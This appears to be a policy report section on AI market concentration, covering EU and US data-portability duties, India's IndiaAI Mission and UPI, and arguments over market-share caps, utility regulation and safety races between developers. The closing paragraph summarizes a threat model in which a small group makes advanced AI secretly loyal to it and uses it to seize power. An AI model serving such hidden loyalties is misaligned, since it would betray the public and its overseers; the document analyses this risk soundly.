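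The third row is a more serious problem for advocates. When the deployer can take some of its experience with it and the government does nothing else, the incumbent switches to Defend, charges five times as much and publishes far less. Welfare falls by more than half. Portability and openness together produce the best result, because the incumbent cannot respond to one by withdrawing the other.

Portability alone isn't always harmful in this model. If k is only 0.1, the incumbent lets the deployer leave anyway, and carried-over experience raises welfare from 154.2 to 193.5. A regulator would therefore need to know k, the strength of the lock-in, before choosing a remedy, but nobody has measured it for a real product in these terms.

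The numbers show which direction the effects could take but do not estimate their likely size. The model assumes that the two AI models are equally capable, that only two prices exist and that the deployer ignores the future when it decides how much to invest. A large lead in quality could outweigh all of these effects. Xu and colleagues caution that their result does not show that any particular portability policy would work.

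### Legal duties that already affect AI

The European Union has the most extensive rules. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large technology companies that the European Commission designates for particular services. The Commission published its first review of the law on 28 April 2026. Kirkwood's *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (2026) reports that many of those consulted wanted the law to cover AI and cloud computing more fully. The Commission decided to enforce the existing duties first. It may still designate some AI services as virtual assistants, a category already in the law, or investigate whether AI needs its own category, according to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*.

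For now the DMA applies to AI mainly through phones, search engines and cloud services. ChatGPT was designated in August 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), that law requires risk assessments, audits and transparency.

The most direct duty concerns Android, which around 60% of European mobile users have. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competing AI services. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on AI services, Google had kept many of these features almost exclusively for its own assistant, Gemini. A rival assistant will be able to respond to a spoken wake word, read what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps, if the user agrees. Rivals' access must be free and work as well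 as Gemini's. Most of the changes are due by 1 August 2027, but Google has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

A second decision on the same day requires Google to give other search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web, anonymised records of what people search for and click on. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on search data, recipients may use the records to improve search but not to train general-purpose AI models. The decision could help a chatbot find current information, but it would not help a new developer build the chatbot's underlying model.

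On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers and gave them six months to comply. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that they will have to expand data portability and let users switch between software services offered through their clouds. This could matter for AI because both clouds sell access to models. A separate investigation into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services is still under way.

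The EU Data Act applies to cloud providers of any size. The Act's switching rules aim to let a customer end one contract, start another and move its "exportable data and digital assets", in the words of a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*. The law firm DLA Piper says the rules cover infrastructure, platforms and software that customers reach on demand over a network. Access to a hosted AI model seems to fit that description, but the law's definition doesn't mention models. A customer could probably recover its own prompts and training examples, but it would have a much weaker claim to a fine-tuned version of a closed model, because the law excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property.

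From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge customers for switching, including for transferring data out of their systems. Customers will still pay their own migration costs, as Nordqvist notes in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (2026). The EU may relax some of the rules. The Commission has proposed exemptions for certain older contracts as part of a wider package of amendments, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on that package in October.

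In the United States, the main duty comes from a court case. Federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered it to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. AI developers could benefit, because Mehta treated chatbots as emerging rivals to search engines. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause the data sharing. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, published after the EU's July decision, described American courts as still working to impose such remedies.

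### Portability that works only on paper

A company can comply with a portability rule and still give its rivals nothing useful. Google's first offer of search data under the DMA removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission, and excluded AI chatbots. Rivals showed no meaningful interest. Data on rare searches is valuable because a small search engine sees too few of them to learn which results people want, while it already has plenty of data on common searches. Google said it removed the queries to protect privacy, but PPC Land reports that this left the data close to useless for competitors.

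The Commission responded with much more detailed rules. Google must now remove names and other identifiers, suppress queries that contain rare terms such as passwords or street addresses, and place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. It may charge for the cost of sharing plus a reasonable return, and recipients must pass independent audits. These rules should make the data more useful, but they came after two years of talks. Google's duties began in March 2024, but its final price offer isn't due until January 2027, and a model developer could release several generations of models in that time.

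AI developers could similarly comply without helping anyone leave. A developer could export every chat but omit the assistant's memory, or accept a common API format but reserve its best features for its own format. Detailed rules about files and formats would always lag behind new features. The Android order instead requires Google to give others access as effective as its own, including to new functions of the 11 features as they appear.

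Regulators could also test whether customers can switch providers in practice. Xu and colleagues propose comparing teams with different amounts of experience with one AI model as they adapt both that model and a rival to the same standard of quality. The teams' knowledge is portable if experience saves them as much work on the rival as on the familiar model. If it saves work only on the familiar model, an export feature is not enough to make switching easy.

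Even a remedy that people use may barely change market shares. PPC Land reports that a University of Antwerp analysis found the DMA's remedies had moved about six million EU users to the Firefox browser, while Google kept about 90% of the search market. Committed advocates can accept that result if people stayed with Google by choice. It is less reassuring to a government worried about outages or shared errors, because those risks depend on how many people use one provider, regardless of whether they chose it freely.

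## The case for public infrastructure

Being free to leave a provider does little for customers if no rival is good enough to switch to. Supporters of public infrastructure think such rivals are scarce because entering the market costs too much. They argue that if a government pays for the most expensive layer of an industry and opens it to everyone on equal terms, many firms can build on it and compete.

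Suppose the customers of AI models pay $10 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend $2.5 billion a year on training before it can sell anything. The market can then support at most four developers. If a public facility covers $2 billion of each developer's training, each needs only $500 million of its own, and the same market could support 20. In general, the largest number of firms that can break even is

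n = M / (F − S)

where M is the industry's yearly margin over running costs, F is what each firm must spend before it can compete, and S is the part that the public supplies.

In payments, F is roughly fixed. An app needs a connection to every bank, and spending ten times as much doesn't make the connection better. In AI, a developer that spends ten times as much on training usually gets a better model, so the leaders can respond to a public facility by spending more, which raises F for anyone who wants to match them. Public infrastructure is therefore more likely to bring in competitors at the cheap end of the market than at the frontier.

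### What UPI is supposed to prove

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that India's digital systems show how "public alternatives can prevent the concentration that AI is likely to intensify". Its main example is UPI, which carried about 70% of India's digital payment volume in the year to March 2024. The report credits UPI's openness with preventing the lock-in common in payment systems elsewhere.

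That evidence is about the rails, not the apps. Three apps start over 95% of UPI payments, and UPI's share of digital payments would still be 70% if a single app started them all. The World Bank is right that no private company owns the network and can shut others out of it. But if concentration means that most people rely on a few companies, UPI has not prevented it. The World Bank is more cautious about AI, where it says the effect of public infrastructure and open models will depend on whether countries enforce the necessary policies and on international coordination that doesn't yet exist.

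Indian officials make a similar comparison. The Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) says that UPI made payments open and inclusive and that AI is now following the same path. *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a discussion paper from the office of the government's principal scientific adviser, proposes treating computing power, data and models as "shared public utilities, rather than proprietary assets". Jain argues that a handful of global firms hold these resources and therefore decide who gets to innovate.

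Jain proposes that the government start with directories, common descriptions of datasets and standard rules for access, and add shared exchanges for data and compute later, rather than build one giant platform. Jain concedes that a badly designed access layer could create new bottlenecks and shut out smaller institutions.

### Compute, data and models

Each of these resources removes a different barrier to entry.

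| What the public shares | Barrier it lowers | Barriers it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The cost of renting chips | Training data, skilled staff, customers |
| Data | The cost of collecting and licensing training material | Chips, and the leaders' records of how people use their products |
| Models | The cost of training from scratch | Chips to run the model, and the need to replace it as better ones appear |

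Public compute is the form of public infrastructure least like UPI. NPCI can open UPI to everyone because one more payment costs it almost nothing, but an hour on a chip can go to only one user. When demand exceeds supply, whoever runs a public computing service has to decide who gets the chips, and that decision can determine which companies survive.

Data doesn't run out in this way, and it can be cheap. In Malawi, a partnership between the World Bank and a national research network signed 15 agreements with media houses and government agencies. These raised the amount of good audio available in Chichewa from about 35 hours to more than 10,000, at an estimated cost of under $10 an hour. The collection cost roughly $100,000, which would rent 16 chips for a year at India's subsidised price. So far only researchers can use it, on non-commercial terms, so it does not yet help startups that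 sell products.

A public dataset also can't replace what a leading developer learns from its own users. The World Bank describes a loop in which more users produce more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Giving people ownership of their own data would not break this loop, because even if many users withdrew their data, the company could predict their behaviour from the data of similar people. The World Bank therefore favours collective arrangements, such as cooperatives in which people pool their data and bargain over its use, although these exist only as small pilots.

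A published model saves the most money of the three because someone else has already paid to train it. The World Bank says in its summary of the report that developing countries can adapt existing models without spending billions of dollars to build their own. A hospital group could fine-tune an open-weight model on local medical records for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

### How the IndiaAI Mission supplies chips

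India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (a little over $1 billion) over five years. Menon's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (2026) lists the mission's seven parts, including compute, datasets, startup finance, training courses and safety. Compute takes more than 40% of the budget, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026).

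The Mission mostly subsidises chips that private companies own. By October 2026, 14 companies had won bids to supply graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, as reported in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). They include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. The process works as follows:

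1. Companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest bids averaged about ₹115 over the first three rounds, and about ₹140 for Nvidia's H100.
2. A startup, university or government body applies through an online portal and states how many hours it needs. Officials check that it is eligible and look more closely at large requests.
3. The successful applicant pays about ₹65 an hour on average, or roughly 70 US cents. For an H100 the price is ₹92, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. The government pays the rest.

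The average subsidy is therefore about ₹50 an hour, or 43% of the bid price. Jain puts the usual global price at more than ₹200 an hour, so most of the saving comes from the low bids.

The IndiaAI Mission set out to offer 10,000 GPUs, and the official count now exceeds 38,000. That number includes chips that suppliers have agreed to provide but may not have installed. By June 2025, suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 approved GPUs, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

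Spending has lagged much further behind. The Mission spent ₹192 million in its first financial year and ₹2.57 billion in the next nine months, according to ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026), which covers a parliamentary committee's report. The total is less than 3% of the five-year budget. Officials blamed the time it took to set up institutions and agree on guidelines. For 2026–27 the ministry asked for ₹20 billion and received half.

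### Who uses the chips

By March 2026 the Mission had approved 190 projects. Government bodies ran 78 of them, startups and small businesses 76, and universities and researchers 27, according to IANS (2026). The money is much less evenly spread. Takshashila Institution put the compute subsidy at more than ₹11 billion. It found that over 85% of the subsidy went to building Indian generative models, and it named only seven recipients.

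Experts disagree about whether that is a mistake. Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, interviewed Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India, who wants the government to concentrate its GPUs on "a few deserving players" because scale matters so much at the frontier. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, would give researchers in fields such as language and safety a basic GPU allowance with little paperwork. He would also give startups with useful products an initial allocation, and more if they showed results. Balaji's approach gives India a better chance of producing a strong model, but it uses public money to create the kind of concentration that public infrastructure is meant to reduce.

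Official figures do not show clearly how heavily the chips are used. In August 2026 the government told parliament that the total for 237 projects was 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That would keep 38,000 GPUs busy for about ten days. But ₹11 billion in subsidies at ₹50 an hour would pay for 220 million hours, enough to keep the whole pool busy for nearly eight months. The subsidy figure probably includes money the government has promised but not paid, since the whole Mission had spent under ₹3 billion by December 2025.

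A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government now plans to let suppliers sell spare capacity to customers abroad at commercial rates. Low uptake is a problem for the argument for public compute, which assumes that a shortage of affordable chips holds new firms back.

The terms of the offer may be part of the problem. One consultant told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases creates "real operational risk" for companies fine-tuning models, and training a large model from scratch takes weeks or months. Subbarao added that many of the chips are better suited to inference (running a finished model) than to frontier training. Startups increasingly want chips for inference, but they also want prices they can rely on for longer than a few weeks.

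Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the government should spend more on data instead of computing power. Competition will make a given amount of computing power cheaper without India's help, and chips bought today will be out of date within a few years, but nobody else has much reason to collect data in India's smaller languages. The argument is strong for companies that adapt existing models but weaker for a company trying to match the leaders this year, because the price of last year's capability may fall while the cost of reaching the frontier rises.

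India's own data platform, AIKosh, has attracted modest use so far. By December 2025, its 11,000 registered users had made 26,000 downloads, an average of about 2.4 each. The platform held 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau.

The latest round of bidding shifts more risk to the government. The state will buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs in advance and allocate it as people apply. One official gave example prices of ₹57 an hour for an Intel chip and ₹168 for an AMD one. At those prices, buying every hour would cost between ₹25 billion and ₹74 billion, and the higher figure is about 70% of the Mission's budget. If demand stays low, taxpayers will have paid for time nobody uses. Martin Tisné warned of "white elephant" data centres of this kind at a panel discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic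 Funding for Equitable Compute Access*.

### The models India has produced

More than 500 teams applied to build models under the Mission, and by August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals. The models released so far include two language models from the startup Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, a speech model from Gnani.AI and a video generator from Avataar AI.

One of the newest is Chariot-1, a language model and a speech generator released in November 2026. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and foreign models designed mainly for English tend to split Indian scripts into many more of them, which makes each sentence slower and more expensive to process. To reduce the number of tokens, the Chariot team mapped 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters. Indian text then needs as little as 40% of the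 tokens it needs with OpenAI's method. With the same computing power, the model also performed 5% to 8% better on Indian languages, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The team released the shared alphabet as open source, so competitors can use it too.

The IndiaAI Mission has helped to create models that compete in Indian languages, but it has not produced a general rival to OpenAI or Google. Some of these models outperform leading frontier models on regional tests, especially at understanding documents, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. But Takshashila Institution still places American and Chinese developers at the cutting edge of difficult reasoning.

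It has also departed from the idea of AI as a public good. The government confirmed in its August reply that the teams that build the models keep the intellectual property. A team may choose to publish its model, as the Chariot team did with its alphabet, but the subsidy alone does not make the model available to everyone. The government could instead require any developer that receives a large allocation of chips to release the finished model's parameters.

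### Public AI elsewhere

Switzerland has come closer to building a fully public model. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the national supercomputing centre to release Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data and code as well as the parameters, so the World Bank classes Apertus as open source, a stricter category than open-weight, which includes DeepSeek's models. At release, Apertus did well against other fully open models but trailed the best commercial ones.

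By October 2025 the European Union had selected 19 "AI factories", which give startups and researchers technical help and time on public supercomputers. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, offering researchers chips, data and models through a common portal. Much of what it offers comes from technology companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million of computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. The pilot makes research cheaper, but it relies partly on voluntary contributions from companies whose dominance public compute is supposed to offset.

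All these programmes are tiny compared with private investment. The World Bank expects the largest American cloud companies to spend about 2% of US GDP, or roughly $600 billion, on AI infrastructure in 2026.

| Programme | Public budget | Time the American companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | A little over $1 billion over five years | About 16 hours |
| US research resource, full version proposed in 2023 | $2.6 billion over six years | About a day and a half |
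| EU supercomputers and AI factories | €10 billion, 2021 to 2027 | About a week |

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of the private money pays for serving customers rather than training new models. But even a tenth of it would be several times the three public budgets combined. Public budgets of this size can provide useful compute to universities, specialised companies and developers working in neglected languages, but they cannot support several new competitors at the frontier.

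The private spending could prove excessive. The World Bank compares it to the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, after which companies were using only 2.7% of their fibre-optic lines. If AI companies have also overbuilt, governments that wait could buy computing power very cheaply, while those that signed long contracts would have overpaid.

### Why compute and open weights need each other

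Public compute has limited use without open models. If the 9.3 million GPU-hours in the Indian government's reply were spread evenly, each project would get about 39,000, enough to run eight GPUs for nearly seven months. Meta used almost 800 times as many to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024. A startup with 39,000 GPU-hours can't train anything comparable, and it can't load a closed model such as ChatGPT's onto public chips, because OpenAI doesn't release the parameters. To do useful work, it has to start from a model that someone else has published.

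Companies need affordable compute to run open models without depending on the largest technology firms. A model with 105 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 210 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a company needs at least three to load the model, and probably four to serve customers. Running four for a year costs about ₹3.2 million at the Mission's subsidized price and ₹7 million at ₹200 per GPU per hour. Without the subsidy, many companies would rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which also sell access to AI models.

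Combining the two still leaves everyone dependent on whoever publishes the open models. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models released openly has fallen steadily since 2020. A government can fund a public model like Apertus as insurance, but companies will use it only if it is reasonably close in quality to the alternatives.

Sarvam's plans show how the combination might work. The company, which received subsidised GPUs, has announced a service that will run open-weight models, including several from China, for customers. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan describe the resulting debate over whether a company with public support should build a business around foreign models. The answer depends on the purpose of the subsidy. The plan is disappointing if the government wants India to make its own models, but it is what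 the government should hope for if the aim is to give Indian businesses more suppliers to choose from, since a local company would offer several developers' models.

### Who controls the shared layer

Public rails can give their operator a monopoly, as critics point out. Every UPI payment, for example, depends on NPCI's system and rules. But because NPCI is a non-profit supervised by the central bank, it has less reason than a private owner to charge high fees.

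NPCI has conflicts of interest. Its volume cap exempts the apps of the banks that own it. It also has its own payment app, BHIM, and card network, RuPay. When India first let people link credit cards to UPI in 2022, it began with RuPay cards and left out Visa and Mastercard.

The central bank considered creating a competitor to NPCI. In a 2019 policy paper, it noted the risk of relying on one operator for so much of the country's retail payments. In August 2020, it invited companies to apply to run rival networks. Applicants would need at least ₹5 billion in capital. They could operate for profit but would have to connect to NPCI's systems as far as possible. Reliance applied with Google and Facebook, Amazon joined a group that included Visa, and the Tata group led another. The central bank eventually shelved the plan because, according to officials, the applicants had proposed nothing really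 new.

The list of applicants weakens the case for a second network. Google already ran one of the two largest payment apps, and a licence would have given it a stake in the rails as well. India would have reduced its dependence on NPCI by giving more power to the companies it was trying to restrain. A better remedy would be to reform NPCI, for instance by moving BHIM to a separate owner and giving independent apps a say in the rules.

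Public AI infrastructure needs a single operator less than a payment system does. Payments work best when everyone joins one network, but a startup gains nothing from using the same data centre as its competitors. India already buys GPU time from many suppliers, so the failure of one would not stop the rest. Once a developer has published a model or dataset, others can keep copies that no operator can take back.

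The power to allocate chips is harder to spread, and India is giving the allocator a financial interest in one of the applicants. The government expects to take a 1% to 2% stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised compute, according to the Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission Support*. A startup competing with Sarvam would then have to apply to one of its rival's shareholders for chips.

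## The case against limiting market share

Of these tools, only a share cap forces the leading company to turn away customers who want its product. Critics of India's rule say PhonePe and Google Pay have done nothing to justify such a restriction. In AI, dividing the market could also waste a great deal of money because training is so expensive, and closely matched developers might neglect safety to stay ahead.

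### A share that the leader earned

ICRIER, an Indian economic research institute, argues that attempts to push the leading payment apps below a 30% market share are misplaced. It says network effects tend to concentrate these markets, so an arbitrary cap "to mimic a competitive outcome" is counterproductive.

A cap reduces a leader's share by forcing it to refuse people, whereas in a competitive market it would lose share when a rival made a better offer. Suppose ten newcomers to UPI compare the apps and six choose PhonePe. During a sign-up freeze, those six have to settle for their second choice, which gains users without having done anything to win them. An app close to the 30% cap also has little reason to improve, since it couldn't keep the customers it attracted. Market shares would look more competitive, but every app would face less competitive pressure.

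Business Standard's December 2022 editorial *Growth restrictions* similarly argued that it makes no sense to penalise a company for winning customers and that India's competition authority should handle any abuse. But it overstated the harm by claiming that the leaders would have to decline payments from existing customers, when NPCI's procedure stops only new sign-ups. The cap may do harm even before NPCI enforces it. In 2024 PhonePe gave it as one reason for delaying its stock market listing, according to Shinde, who interviewed the company's technology chief, Rahul Chari.

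ICRIER's explanation fits UPI less well than a closed network, because UPI users can pay each other even if they use different apps. But interoperability can concentrate a market in another way. Toth, Roessler and Tsai (2026) simulated India's payment market with and without UPI and found that UPI increased both innovation and concentration. This may be because an app on a shared network can reach every bank's customers immediately, so a popular or well-funded app can grow nationwide.

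PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, said in October 2026 that 600 million Indians have yet to join UPI and that rivals face "no barrier to entry", Business Standard reported. He also said that more than 100 payment apps now operate and that the cap dates from WhatsApp's entry, when the market was very different, according to Free Press Journal's *'Lowest In World'*. WhatsApp is now one of the smaller apps asking NPCI for help against the leaders.

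Recent figures partly support him. PhonePe and Google Pay's combined share fell from 85.1% in October 2024 to 77% two years later, although NPCI had not enforced the cap. Google Pay accounted for most of the fall, dropping from 37.4% to 31.9%. PhonePe lost only 2.6 percentage points, and at that pace it would take almost 12 more years to fall to the 30% cap.

The best reply to PhonePe is that winning customers on UPI is expensive, even though joining it is cheap. Nigam says that PhonePe invested $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion in its UPI business over a decade. He told Business Standard (*Still have 600 mn users left to acquire on UPI*, 2026) that PhonePe had signed up a little over half of all UPI customers. If that means about 240 million people, PhonePe spent roughly $7 on each. A new app that spent as much could not earn it back from ordinary payments, which carry no merchant fee. Cornelli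 and colleagues list the leaders' advantages as a wider user base, larger marketing budgets and dedicated customer support, at least two of which take money.

The brokerage Emkay argues that PhonePe also benefited from early limits on using mobile numbers across UPI apps, according to NewsX's *Limited mobile number interoperability favoured Walmart-backed PhonePe*. If so, part of PhonePe's lead came from the kind of closed network that UPI was supposed to replace.

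Takshashila Institution's *Introduce MDR and Make UPI Sustainable* (2026) calls the cap "deeply flawed" but also denies that the two leaders dominate because their apps are dramatically better. Like NPCI's chief executive, it attributes their dominance to the lack of a merchant fee, and it proposes charging large merchants about 0.3% while small ones continue to pay nothing. Nigam also wants a fee, of 0.4%. If apps earned the fee in proportion to their payments, PhonePe would collect the most, so a fee would not necessarily reduce concentration. But unlike a cap, it would give smaller apps a reason to compete for each customer.

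### Whether customers could switch during an outage

Chari calls systemic risk "a solved engineering problem" because customers can replace one UPI app with another. PhonePe itself depended on a partner bank, Yes Bank. In 2020, regulators froze withdrawals there, which disrupted PhonePe's service for what Nigam called "24 stressful hours". PhonePe then moved to ICICI Bank.

Manur argues in *Flawed regulation can undermine the digital payment ecosystem* that customers and shops often use several apps, so they can switch "without the slightest friction" if one fails. He also asks why NPCI's rule exempts banks' own apps, since a failure at a bank's app would be just as disruptive.

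Switching is easy only for someone who has already set up a second app. Without one, Alice would have to install an app and link her bank account at the till. *UPI* (Balakrishnan and Srinivasan, 2025) reports that a major payment app went offline for hours in 2025, "crippling local commerce". It doesn't name the app or estimate the lost sales, but an outage would be unlikely to have that effect if switching were easy for everyone.

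Some opponents of a cap recommend a more specific remedy, which is for every shop to display a payment code that any network can read, so that customers could still pay when UPI fails. In early 2025, India had about 658 million UPI codes, which card apps such as Visa's cannot read, and only 67 million Bharat QR codes, which work with all the major networks. Takshashila Institution counted six major UPI outages in the previous year, including one that lasted five hours.

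### Training four models instead of one

In AI, the cost of duplication is a stronger objection to caps. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the usual example, because a second set under the same street costs as much as the first and delivers the same water.

Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* why the market for foundation models might become concentrated. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each use, and a relatively low cost each time someone uses it. The training cost per customer falls as the developer gains customers. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and check documents, so the developer can spread the training cost over many industries.

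Suppose training a model costs $12 billion a year, running it costs $1 per task, and customers want 10 billion tasks a year. If n developers each train their own model, the average cost per task is

(n × training cost + running cost) / number of tasks

The table compares one developer with four, the fewest that a 30% cap allows, at the original level of demand and at ten times that level.

| Developers | Tasks a year | Training | Running | Average cost per task |
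|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | $12 billion | $10 billion | $2.20 |
| 4 | 10 billion | $48 billion | $10 billion | $5.80 |
| 1 | 100 billion | $12 billion | $100 billion | $1.12 |
| 4 | 100 billion | $48 billion | $100 billion | $1.48 |

At the lower level of demand, the cap adds $36 billion a year to the cost of the same number of tasks, or $3.60 per task. Once demand grows tenfold, the extra cost falls to $0.36 per task. But training costs are growing too. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models roughly triples each year, or grows almost tenfold in two years. If training costs and demand both grew tenfold, the extra cost per task would stay at $3.60.

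Korinek and Vipra describe "a growing force towards natural monopoly", but say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster. A market with the costs of a natural monopoly can still attract many investors who hope to back the survivor. By September 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of its rivals a year earlier. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

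The example also leaves out what customers gain from competition. A monopolist whose costs are $2.20 might charge $8, and customers would then be better off with four wasteful competitors charging $5.80. Competition could also bring costs down faster. The four developers' combined costs would have to be 62% lower than in the example to match the single developer's $22 billion total. That is a large reduction, but OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% within 18 months of GPT-4's release. Some of that reduction would probably have happened without competitors, so the figure doesn't show how much competition contributed.

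Four AI models don't duplicate each other the way four sets of pipes would, because developers try different methods and one of them may find something the others missed. A hospital can also check one developer's answers against another's.

A regulator could limit a developer's share without making anyone repeat its training. The leader could license its model to three other companies, which would each run it on their own servers and find their own customers. That would avoid the extra $36 billion and reduce the damage from an outage at any one company, but all four services would share the model's mistakes. Publishing the model's parameters would let any number of companies use it, but someone would still have to pay for the training. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it makes its money from advertising.

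### Regulating a developer as a utility

If one or a few developers can supply AI most cheaply, a government could let them grow while regulating how they treat customers. Korinek and Vipra draw on the law that governs public utilities such as electricity companies. They mainly propose a duty not to discriminate, which would require a developer to serve similar customers on similar terms. A company that sold both models and applications could not favour its own applications over its rivals'.

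The release of GPT-4 illustrates the concern. OpenAI offered the model early to selected companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, so a language-learning company competing with Duolingo had to wait. Waiting is a minor disadvantage when several models are equally good, but it could put the company out of business if only one developer had a model that could do the work.

Korinek and Vipra want governments to scrutinise mergers, encourage common technical interfaces and, in some cases, require companies to share data. They do not recommend leaving a monopoly in place and setting its prices. Those who argue for full utility regulation go further, and have to explain how a regulator would choose the price.

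In the example, a price of $2.20 covers the single developer's costs. A price of $1 would encourage every use worth more than the cost of running the model, but would leave the $12 billion training bill unpaid. The regulator would need to know both the running cost and the training cost, which the developer has an incentive to exaggerate. If the regulator instead allowed a fixed percentage return on investment, the developer could raise its profit by buying more chips than it needed. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson identified this problem in regulated industries in 1962.

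The product changes too quickly for conventional price regulation as well. A unit of electricity is the same from year to year, but OpenAI updated GPT-4 six times in less than 18 months, making it more than three times faster and able to process 16 times as much text. A price that a regulator had fixed at launch would have ended up about 12 times too high. A duty to treat customers equally is easier to enforce because the regulator does not need to know the right price, but it still lets the developer overcharge everyone equally.

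A developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster, and may extend its lead even if it sells the model to nobody. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, and neither a cap nor a utility rule directly addresses it. A cap on the developer's sales would reduce the money available for research but would not limit its internal use of the model. Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leader's best tools, with exceptions for safety.

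### Whether close rivals take more risks

Competition policy and AI policy could conflict most directly over safety. Korinek and Vipra warn that competition may lead developers to cut corners on safety research. They write that if AI becomes dangerous enough, governments will have to give up some benefits of a competitive market to protect people from greater harm.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known version of this argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

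Each team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams, or how much they mind losing. Suppose everyone knows everyone else's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. The second team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s, or reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ and win. Cutting safety pays if

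s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ / e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With e at 0.5 and a gap (Δ) of 0.4, the leader chooses 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

With more teams, the gap in capability between the top two is usually smaller. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap with n teams is 1 / (n + 1). With e at 1, the average risk of disaster is n / (n + 1), or 67% with two teams and 80% with four. A team with no rivals would choose full safety. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

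These percentages illustrate the logic and do not predict the risk. In the formula, a market share cap could narrow the gap by moving revenue from the leader to its rivals. But it would also lower the enmity by making winning less valuable and losing less damaging, since even the best developer could serve only 30% of the market. If the cap halved both the gap and the enmity, Δ / e would stay the same, and so would the risk. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

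The theory also depends on a single race with a single winner, but developers sell many versions of their models, and customers may leave after a serious failure. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield accept that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, but point out that customers, liability law and regulation usually push them to invest more. Those pressures are weakest when the harm falls on people who never bought the product, or is so large that no company could pay for it.

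### Whether one developer would be safer

Having only one developer would end the race between rivals but also remove the restraint they place on each other. Korinek and Vipra write that if AI came to perform most cognitive work, market concentration would probably bring "an unprecedented accumulation of power" to whoever controlled it. They see preventing excessive concentration as a way to check that power as well as to protect customers.

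In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how concentration in AI could, in an extreme case, lead to a coup. Anyone who tries to seize a country by force today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could replace many of them. The danger is greatest if a small group has exclusive access to the most capable systems, or has secretly made those systems loyal to its members. Having several developers with similar capabilities could help other institutions detect and resist such an attempt.

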